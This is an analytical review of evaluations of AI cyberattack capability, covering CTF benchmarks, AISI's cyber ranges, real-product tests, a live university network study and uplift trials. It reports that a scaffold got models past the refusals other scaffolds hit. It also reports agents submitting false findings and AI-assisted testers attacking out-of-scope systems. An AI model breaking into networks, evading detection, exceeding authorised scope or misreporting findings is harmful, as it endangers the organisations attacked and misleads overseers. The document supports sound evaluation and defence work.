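Published estimates of how quickly attackers act differ even more. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year is 80 days.

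Rapid7 tracked only 43 newly exploited flaws, all of high or critical severity. Attackers could use 34 of them without a password or any action by a victim. VulnCheck's figure includes flaws that are much less convenient for attackers and some that had been public for more than four years. In its data, attackers exploited 23 percent of the flaws on or before the day of publication and another 15 percent within the next month. So attackers may exploit a severe, easily reached flaw that they want within days of publication, but they take months to start using many of the others they eventually exploit.

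Rapid7's 71 percent is a share of the flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit 71 percent of all new flaws within a week.

Attacks may be getting faster, but the evidence for a general speedup is weaker than VulnCheck's median suggests. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which can also happen when fewer old flaws join the list. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at around 200, as in 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.

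### Were exploits ever scarce?

Attackers use only a small share of flaws, possibly because they already have more exploits than they need. In that case, a model that writes another thousand would add little risk. The other possible explanation is that exploits have been expensive, so attackers have been selective about which flaws they use, and cheaper exploits would lead them to use more.

The work-averse attacker model supports both views. It predicts that attackers will normally ignore most exploits. But Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, an attacker could deploy it at any time, even for a small gain. The attacker would then resemble the all-powerful attacker of older security theory, who eventually exploits every available flaw.

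Exploits weren't very expensive to buy even before AI. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied a market where they sold for $150 to $8,000. Mythos Preview's Windows kernel exploits cost about $2,000 each in model fees, which is within that range. But this comparison understates the change, because a seller can spread the cost of developing one exploit over many buyers. New exploits also typically reached the market about six months apart, while a model could, within days, produce one for the particular flaw an attacker needs.

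If exploits were never scarce, making them easier to produce should have little effect on how fast the number of exploited flaws grows. Yearly additions to CISA's catalog roughly fit this explanation, having grown by 30 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in 2026. VulnCheck's count of early exploitations, which has held steady at about 200, fits too. VulnCheck concludes that the impact of AI has been "real but modest." Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that a surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized," and that only 8 percent of the threat reports the company tracked describe AI as part of an operation.

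The second explanation predicts that the number of exploited flaws will start to keep pace with the number published, and that attackers will move on to less attractive flaws. Google's count has grown quickly, but not mainly through less attractive flaws. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk went from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Google uses that rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and often on a wide scale, as Greig (2026) explains in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Selective attackers would choose those flaws, so the increase seems to come more from attackers finding and using more high-risk flaws than from their becoming less selective.

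OpenEMR is better evidence for the second explanation. The work-averse model predicts one exploit per version of a program, but attackers used eight OpenEMR flaws within weeks. Baines describes a small number of attackers with purpose-built tools and thinks AI may have written some of the tools. But different attackers may have preferred different flaws. There is also no data from similar decoys before 2026 to show how unusual this was.

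Through the summer of 2026, the first explanation fits mass attackers better. It could still be wrong, because the data lag behind the technology. VulnCheck's count ends in June, about two months after Mythos Preview appeared, and attackers often exploit flaws months or years after disclosure. CISA adds a flaw to its catalog only once it has evidence of an attack, so it will add some of this autumn's flaws later.

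A model that supplies new zero-days on demand would help skilled groups that attack chosen targets more than it helps mass attackers. These groups are more likely to need an exploit for one particular system, and old exploits don't work on a victim who installs every patch. But such a model could also make the groups' stockpiles of zero-days less valuable. The zero-days in RAND's study lasted 6.9 years because outsiders rarely found the same flaws. According to Hinton, some researchers now publish flaws immediately instead of giving vendors the usual 90 days, reasoning that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. If they are right, stockpiled flaws may not stay secret for long.

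## Does success in tests carry over to real networks?

Records of attacks lag months behind the models, so they can't yet show what this autumn's models would do to a company's network. Testers can get an earlier answer by making their tests more realistic. The second premise, that success carries over to real targets, looked weak in 2025, when models failed at most tasks harder than breaking into a single vulnerable server. It has looked much stronger since November 2026, when a model took control of a well-secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts.

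### What a CTF task leaves out

In the CTF version of the clinic's booking site, a flag is hidden behind the staff page. The model is given the machine to attack and can assume that it has a flaw. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt." Someone attacking the real clinic would find the booking server among printers, phones and reception computers, and there might be no usable flaw in any of them.

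Knowing that a solution exists also changes how long it makes sense to keep trying. After ten hours of failure on a CTF task, the model should continue because the flag is there, but after ten hours of failure at the clinic it should probably move to another victim. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost points on ExploitGym by quitting early, but a real attacker would save money by giving up on hopeless targets.

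A CTF task has no defenders either, so a model can probe every service on a machine and try thousands of passwords, risking only a wasted run. On the clinic's network, any of this could set off an alert and end the attack.

CTF tasks are harder than real attacks in some ways, because contest designers close off shortcuts that are common in real networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) attributes most real breaches to attackers who reuse stolen credentials, combine bad settings, trick users or exploit unpatched flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

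### Decoys, chains and firewalls

PACEbench adds some of the missing features a few at a time. It starts with 17 single servers, each with a known flaw. Human practitioners had solved these challenges between 30 and 86 percent of the time. The next group mixes flawed servers with fully patched copies of common applications such as WordPress, and the model isn't told how many are flawed. In the third group, the model has to break into one machine to reach the next. The last group puts a flawed web application behind a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks. A model passed a challenge if any of its five attempts captured the flag.

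Liu and colleagues tested seven models in 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 percent on single servers, 26 percent on the mixed networks and 27 percent on the chains. Several models could exploit one flaw when its server was alone, but none could when the server was among patched ones. In one chain, models took over the outermost server but got no further. No model got past any of the three firewalls.

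The paper concluded that current models didn't yet pose a general threat of cyberattack. That was reasonable for the models it tested, but three of them were small, cheap versions, and three firewalls are a very small sample.

AI agents were still weak at chaining attack steps in August 2026. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically links single-flaw test environments into networks. The system produced 1,148 cyber ranges from 287 different attack chains. On these ranges, leading agents were much better at the first break-in than at continuing through the network. Having so many ranges also makes the results less dependent on the quirks of any one network, which is a concern with hand-built ranges because testers have only a few.

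### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. It has four subnets (separate sections of the network) and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The model starts without a password and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

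Small differences in reliability at each step can greatly change how often a model finishes a long chain. If a model completed each step 90 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would finish all 32 in only 3 percent of its runs. At 96 percent per step it would finish 27 percent of runs, and at 98 percent it would finish 52 percent. A failed step matters less in real runs because the model can retry it. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why two models with similar scores on single tasks can get very different results on a range, and why success on a range can rise quickly once a model becomes reliable.

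In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The earlier Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower's network, so its attempts didn't show what it could do with the range's industrial control equipment.

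From the April result, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The test range had no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had also planted a route for the model to find, so the target was still known to be vulnerable, though it was now a whole network instead of one server. The clinic probably isn't much better defended than this, but a bank should be.

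### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and experts from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows account systems for corporate staff, network management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software monitors individual computers.

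Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its task was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research system, which would give it control of the research computers. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
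|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, but even that would be far higher than any rate AISI saw in the spring on The Last Ones, an easier range. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

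How the Astra models got in may matter more than how often they succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its earlier ranges, and considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. A year earlier, models had struggled on PACEbench to follow a chain that somebody had laid out for them, whereas nobody knew beforehand that Zero Energy contained one.

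AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. So the result shows what Astra can do after getting a foothold, but is very little evidence of whether it could get one. If an attacker gets a foothold in one company out of ten, the attack can't succeed more than 10 percent of the time, however good the model is once inside.

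Despite this mistake, the result is still relevant to real attacks. Criminals already gain plenty of footholds through phishing and stolen passwords, and an attacker who has one could use a model for the rest of the attack. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

The range was also easier than intended in other ways. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they didn't work properly on its simulated computers. The models were after a login secret, so this may well have helped them. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onward, including Microsoft's huge autumn batches. Many real companies are just as far behind, but a well-run one wouldn't be.

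It's harder to know whether a network's size helps or hinders an attacker. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI calls "unusual today," according to Zorz. Most organizations use cloud services to manage logins and security. In a larger company, an attacker can exploit more forgotten servers and careless employees, but also has much more to search through. The company's cloud systems may be harder or easier to break into than the systems AISI built.

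Anyone using the public version of Astra would also face safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test. The results therefore describe what the model can do, and what somebody could do with it if the safeguards failed, rather than what an ordinary customer can do. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling," because better tools or a human guide could help the model do more.

### Current software and devices

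Even a careful simulation is built by testers, whereas Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real products. Its 226 challenges each have a concrete goal and target current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular plants no flaws in them. Some challenges require the model to discover a zero-day, and others let it use a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 percent. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

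| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular's experts evidently couldn't predict well which challenges would be difficult for a model. This weakens any claim that a model has reached the level of a "medium" or "hard" target. However, neither model had any success at the top level, which suggests that the experts recognized the most difficult targets.

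Some of the successes were serious. Astra found a zero-day in the newest release of a widely used database system and developed an exploit that ran its own code on the server. An attacker with network access to such a server could use the exploit to read its data. Astra also exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way to let an app with permission to read text messages also change and delete them.

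FrontierCyber tests attacks on individual products. This covers the part of an attack that Zero Energy's router mistake may have made easier, but not what happens afterward. A database exploit helps only an attacker who can reach the database. FrontierCyber is still much better evidence about real targets than a benchmark of old flaws, because the victims run the same software that it tests.

Irregular also concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so this doesn't necessarily contradict AISI, which describes its Zero Energy network as hardened. That network followed good design practice, but it lacked some protections and recent patches, and nobody was defending it. Time and tooling also matter. In OpenAI's own test, Astra's 41-hour exploit did work on a browser's public release.

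Success on Zero Energy doesn't show that Astra would get past PACEbench's firewalls, because security software on a computer is a different obstacle from a filter in front of a website. But PACEbench required a new way around current, well-maintained software, and a model that finds zero-days in databases and browsers has a decent chance of finding one. The 2025 result is no longer a good reason to think a web firewall will stop a leading model.

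### A live university network

In 2025, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten security professionals on the real computer science networks of a large research university. They had permission to test the networks, which contained around 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The university patched its systems regularly and used firewalls. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. The agents and the professionals had the same kind of computer and student-level accounts.

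The researchers also built their own agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor directs helper agents and a separate module checks each suspected flaw before reporting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Each finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The table also includes any scores Lin and colleagues reported for the agents on Cybench, a set of CTF tasks.

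| Attacker | Cybench | Valid findings | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | – | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | – | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | – | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. Every professional found at least one critical flaw, the kind that gives an attacker control of a system, so the university's network wasn't especially hard to attack despite its defenses.

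Existing scaffolds did much worse. OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent in under two hours. Two other scaffolds refused the task and one got stuck while exploring the network, so all three found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same models as the two scaffolds that refused, but it had no refusals. With GPT-5, the result ranged from refusing the task to outscoring half of the professionals, depending only on the software around the model.

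The agents also reported flaws that weren't there. Almost half of the findings from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were wrong, whereas eight of the ten people made no false reports. A wrong flag in a CTF task carries no penalty, but on a real network somebody has to check each finding, or the attacker wastes effort on false ones. The agents also had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen, which most CTF tasks don't include.

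This study had the most realistic target of any test here, but the attack was less realistic than the one on Zero Energy. Nobody was trying to reach a particular machine or steal anything, and the rules banned destructive actions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and watched for problems, so the test didn't measure whether they would have noticed and stopped a real intruder. The study used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out well before the models that finished The Last Ones, so it is better evidence about how CTF scores relate to real networks than about what current models can do.

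### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview, and reached different conclusions about two skills. For exploit development, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range is wide, from three to 13 months, but the model was clearly ahead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

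It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April and May, 21 notable organizations recorded far more serious vulnerabilities than usual, and the May figure was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search through Project Glasswing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview.

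The review's best example is curl, a data-transfer library that is among the most heavily checked software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which one was a real, low-severity vulnerability and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

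The curl library is only one case, and nearly the hardest a tester could choose. Code that fewer people have checked gives a different result. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organizations used leading models to scan their own public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. Some were critical, including one that would have let an outsider run code on a server used to build a government service. The teams already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place, and they found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. They concluded that how they used a model mattered more than which leading model they used.

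A higher exploit score doesn't necessarily mean that a model will find more flaws in real software. According to Epoch AI, the practical gain in finding flaws was more in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity than in the number of flaws found. Skill at exploitation contributes to this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The importance of finding flaws depends on the attacker. A group that wants a zero-day must be able to both find and exploit a flaw, but one that uses n-days can learn where the flaw was from the vendor's patch. The clear jump in exploit development is therefore enough by itself to make n-day attacks easier.

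### Do CTF scores rank models as ranges do?

When the differences between models are large, CTF scores rank them in roughly the same order as cyber ranges do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored around 70 percent on AISI's expert tasks, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6 percent. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the first models to finish the cyber range The Last Ones.

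The two leading models ranked in a different order on the ranges, though. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the CTF tasks, by less than the margin of error, but the newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often and was the only one of the two to finish Cooling Tower. The CTF scores did not predict this gap, although with ten attempts per range, luck could explain part of it.

CTF scores are worse at showing how far apart models are. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all of the following tests, which run from narrow tasks to a whole network:

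| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's narrow tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's narrow tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: real products | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy: hardened network | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows alone make Astra look like a modest improvement. The narrow tasks had become too easy to separate the models. Zero Energy was too hard for one model but not the other, and a single range like this makes a gradual improvement in skill look like a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. Neither kind of test reliably measures the gap between the models. CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber are more useful for measuring it because both models succeed on them some of the time.

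The university study also suggests that Cybench can understate how much a scaffold matters on a real network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved only about one more Cybench task than CyAgent, but it scored almost three times as high on the live network. Planning and note-taking help far more on a network of 8,000 machines than on a short puzzle. With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but scored slightly lower on the live network. Lin and colleagues ran each agent on the university's network only once, so this small reversal may be due to chance, but the gap between the scaffolds is less likely to be.

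### Working unnoticed

No test described here measures whether a model can complete an attack while people are trying to catch it. Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but nobody read its alerts, investigated them or cut off the intruder. This may be realistic for the clinic, since a small organization often has nobody to watch its network at night, but a bank has a team to do that.

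Speed would matter much more against such a team. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance in every hour of noticing the attack and shutting it out, a figure invented for illustration. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would then have a 45 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would have an 11 percent chance, even though both models have a perfect record on Zero Energy. Astra's quickest run, which Constantin gives as 5 hours and 18 minutes, would go unnoticed 76 percent of the time. In practice the risk of being noticed isn't spread evenly, because a model may spend hours analyzing software on its own computer, where no defender can see it, and then do many easily noticed things within a few minutes.

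The little evidence on stealth doesn't match the exploit scores. On Irregular's narrow evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, even though Astra was far ahead on nearly everything else. A rise in exploit success may therefore overstate the added danger to organizations with good monitoring, while reflecting it fairly well for those with none. But developers have had less reason to test stealth than exploitation, and a success rate of about half is enough for an attacker who can choose among many victims.

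AISI hasn't yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the results can't be compared across companies. The range also didn't test whether a model could keep its access for weeks or do damage once it had control. In April, AISI announced that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy came out of the work that followed, but it still has no defenders who respond to attacks.

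## How much does a model help an attacker, and can a score be turned into a risk estimate?

A model that can break into a company by itself may add a lot to what an attacker can do, or almost nothing, because the attacker may already be able to get in with stolen passwords, purchased exploits or an older model. Uplift is the difference between how well an attacker does with the model and how well the same attacker would do without it, so measuring it requires both numbers.

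### Other ways in

Suppose a model raises an exploit's chance of getting an attacker into a network from 10 to 90 percent. If the attacker has no other way in, access becomes nine times as likely. But if stolen passwords already work on 60 percent of networks, independently of the exploit, the attacker fails only when both routes fail. Without the model, the chance of access is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 64 percent. With the model, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 96 percent, so access is only 1.5 times as likely.

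| Chance that stolen passwords work | Access without the model | Access with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 9 times |
| 30% | 37% | 93% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 64% | 96% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 91% | 99% | 1.1 times |

The model's exploit success is the same in every row. In practice, the two routes probably aren't independent, since a company that is careless with passwords may also be slow to patch. But however much they overlap, the increase in the 60 percent row stays between 1.3 and 1.7 times.

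The average doesn't show which networks are worse off, though. In the 60 percent row, four networks in ten resist stolen passwords, and their chance of a break-in still rises ninefold. Such a model would add the most risk for organizations that had already protected themselves against stolen passwords.

The baseline also differs between attackers. A beginner who has no exploits starts near zero. A gang that can buy an exploit with an 80 percent success rate gains ten percentage points from the same model, and a state agency with its own stock of zero-days may only save time.

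The baseline also changes over time. Once anyone can download a capable model, the next model's uplift is only its improvement over that one. Developers who judge each release separately could therefore miss the cumulative effect, because ten models in a row could each add only a little uplift but together transform what attackers can do.

### People with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people the same tasks with and without AI. Very few controlled studies have done this for cyberattacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial that AISI commissioned to study lower-skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of varying skill, half of them with AI tools, worked on challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting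 vulnerabilities.

The AI made no statistically significant difference in the trial. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, reports that participants had generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges. The AI may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. If each person had contributed a single pass or fail, with about 78 people in each group, a gap of up to about 16 percentage points could have been due to chance. Several challenges per person would narrow that range, but the trial is still better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

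The trial is also evidence about the models of 2025. The follow-up compared AI agents with humans and concluded that, by April 2026, AI had made offensive abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. It measured something different from the trial, because the agents did the work themselves. But if a beginner can hand over the whole job, the agent's own success rate is a fair estimate of what the beginner can achieve with it. Beginners working without AI complete almost no hard tasks, so on those tasks the agent's success rate is also close to the uplift. Exploit tests may therefore have become a better guide to how much models help beginners, because the models can now do more of the work on their own.

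The best evidence on how much a model helps people who already know how to attack a network is a controlled experiment by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*. They sorted 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience in penetration testing (authorized break-ins to find weaknesses) and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had an internet-facing part and an internal part that couldn't be reached directly from outside. The agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without human guidance.

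| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Broke into the outer network | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Made findings in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

How much AI helps an attacker depends heavily on the stage of the attack. AI made no difference to whether people broke into the outer network, because everyone could do that without it. But it made them more than four times as likely to find weaknesses in the internal network. A test that covered only the first break-in would have missed this effect.

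The average score is also misleading because it suggests that people only got in the agent's way. The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but it made no findings inside, while 13 of the 20 guided runs did. People stepped in 1,131 times, most often while trying to extend an attack beyond its first success. A single unguided run is weak evidence, and a stronger model might not have needed the guidance. Still, in this case, testing the model alone would have understated what people could do with it.

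AI also seems to have helped typical testers more than the best ones. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both a higher score and more findings. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, and the best score with AI was 135.

The comparison group had no language model, which is no longer a realistic baseline. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95 percent had used AI tools for that work in the past year. If criminals use AI at a similar rate, the experiment measures a change that has mostly already happened and gives little evidence of how much more a newly released model would add.

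AI had one clear drawback. Fifteen of the people with AI attacked systems outside the area they had permission to test, compared with two of the people without it. The group with AI made 505 such attempts, and the group without it made eight. This could get a hired tester into serious trouble. Criminals don't work within such limits, though stray attacks on other machines might give defenders more chances to notice them.

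Data from a hacking competition suggest that AI helps experienced teams more than inexperienced ones. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results from Hack The Box, a security training company, for 1,078 teams attempting 36 CTF challenges over three days. Among the 120 teams that used AI agents, the experienced ones were considerably more productive, while the less skilled ones did worse than similar teams without AI. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits RAND's trial, in which less skilled people gained little from the AI of the time. If RAND's follow-up is right, less skilled people now gain more.

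### The cost of each stage

An attack can become more common because it gets cheaper, even if its chance of success stays the same. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed in 2025 to measure how much AI lowers the cost of each of the seven stages of an attack. They argue that some stages, such as finding a zero-day, have been so expensive that only well-funded groups could attempt certain attacks, and that a model that makes those stages cheap would remove this barrier.

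The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks, much as economists choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. The paper picked seven, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise. Rodriguez and colleagues used records of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and asked experts to estimate relative costs in past attacks.
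3. Test the model on those stages. The tests should measure how long the work takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user needs and how easily the model can repeat it on other targets, all compared with people or existing tools.
4. Combine the savings into a score for the model.

How much a model helps an attacker depends partly on which stage of the attack it makes cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, of which $8,000 is for the exploit, $1,000 for reconnaissance and $1,000 for everything else. A model that cuts the cost of reconnaissance by 90 percent saves $900. One that cuts the cost of the exploit by 90 percent saves $7,200, which brings the total down to $2,800. After that, even a free exploit would save only another $800, so further gains in exploit success matter less.

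The framework is a good plan for measuring uplift, but DeepMind's first use of it covered only part of the plan and relied on success rates. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private CTF tasks chosen to match the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. They used the results to judge where AI might reduce the time or money an attack takes, but didn't report how many hours or dollars a real attacker would save.

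The detailed results are now mostly of historical interest. Gemini succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts at tasks testing detection avoidance and similar skills, but in only 6 percent of its attempts at exploitation. In Irregular's recent tests, GPT-6 Astra solved every narrow exploitation task and about half of the evasion tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that exploitation has gone from one of the models' weakest skills to one of their strongest. If so, more of the testing should now cover stages such as evasion.

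### The work left after the answer

A model can also lower an attacker's costs by doing part of the work and leaving the rest. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measure how much is left. Their benchmark contains 430 vulnerable programs. For each, a model has to analyze the code, write a proof of concept and write a full exploit, as three separate requests. Security experts rated every proof of concept by how close it would bring somebody to a usable weapon:

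- Level 1: it shows that an outsider can reach the flaw, and gives no real control.
- Level 2: it gives the attacker a limited effect, such as overwriting a small piece of memory.
- Level 3: it gives a strong, reusable ability, such as writing to any address in memory.
- Level 4: it does the damage already, or would after trivial changes.

To check that the levels were meaningful, Saebo and colleagues in effect ran an uplift experiment with AI models as the attackers. Two downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, tried to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from.

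| | Exploits written without a proof of concept | Exploits written with one |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, DeepSeek | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Level 3, MiMo | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Level 4, DeepSeek | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Level 4, MiMo | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

At both levels, the model that did worse on its own gained more from the help. This fits the ways-in example, although the samples are small and the better model had less room to improve. A success rate also doesn't capture all of the uplift. Even where the number of successes rose only a little, the models used far fewer tokens with a proof of concept, so each exploit took less work.

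The ratings involve a lot of judgment. Two experts rating the same proof of concept chose the same level only 53 percent of the time. They agreed 82 percent of the time on whether it belonged in the lower or upper half of the scale, which is the division the benchmark uses to separate safe requests from risky ones.

The experts put 273 of the 430 proofs of concept at level 3 or 4. So asking for a proof of concept often means asking for most of an exploit, although a proof of concept may be no more than a crash. This is partly because the benchmark includes many web applications, where demonstrating a flaw can be almost the same as exploiting it.

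Saebo and colleagues also tested ten models with their safeguards on. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, even low-risk ones. The three downloadable models rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests that the benchmark could check. An ordinary criminal could therefore get more help from a free, downloadable model than from a closed one with a much higher exploit score.

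The scale stops at a working exploit, and none of the measures so far gives a probability that anyone will be harmed.

### Expert estimates tied to CTF tasks

To get a probability, researchers have asked experts what a benchmark result would mean for a real attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this in a two-hour online workshop. In their scenario, a criminal gang uses phishing to get into a large American company, installs malware, and then steals money or data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the gang successfully develops and deploys the malware once the phishing has worked.

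Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25 percent without AI. The workshop's organizers then showed the experts five of Cybench's CTF tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the first and five and a half hours for the last. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

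| Model available to the gang | Estimated chance that the malware step succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40–65% |

The best models now score about as high as Cybench allows, so the bottom row, once a forecast, is now an estimate of the present. Because risk is calculated by multiplying factors together, that estimate implies that losses from this kind of attack would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as high if nothing else changed.

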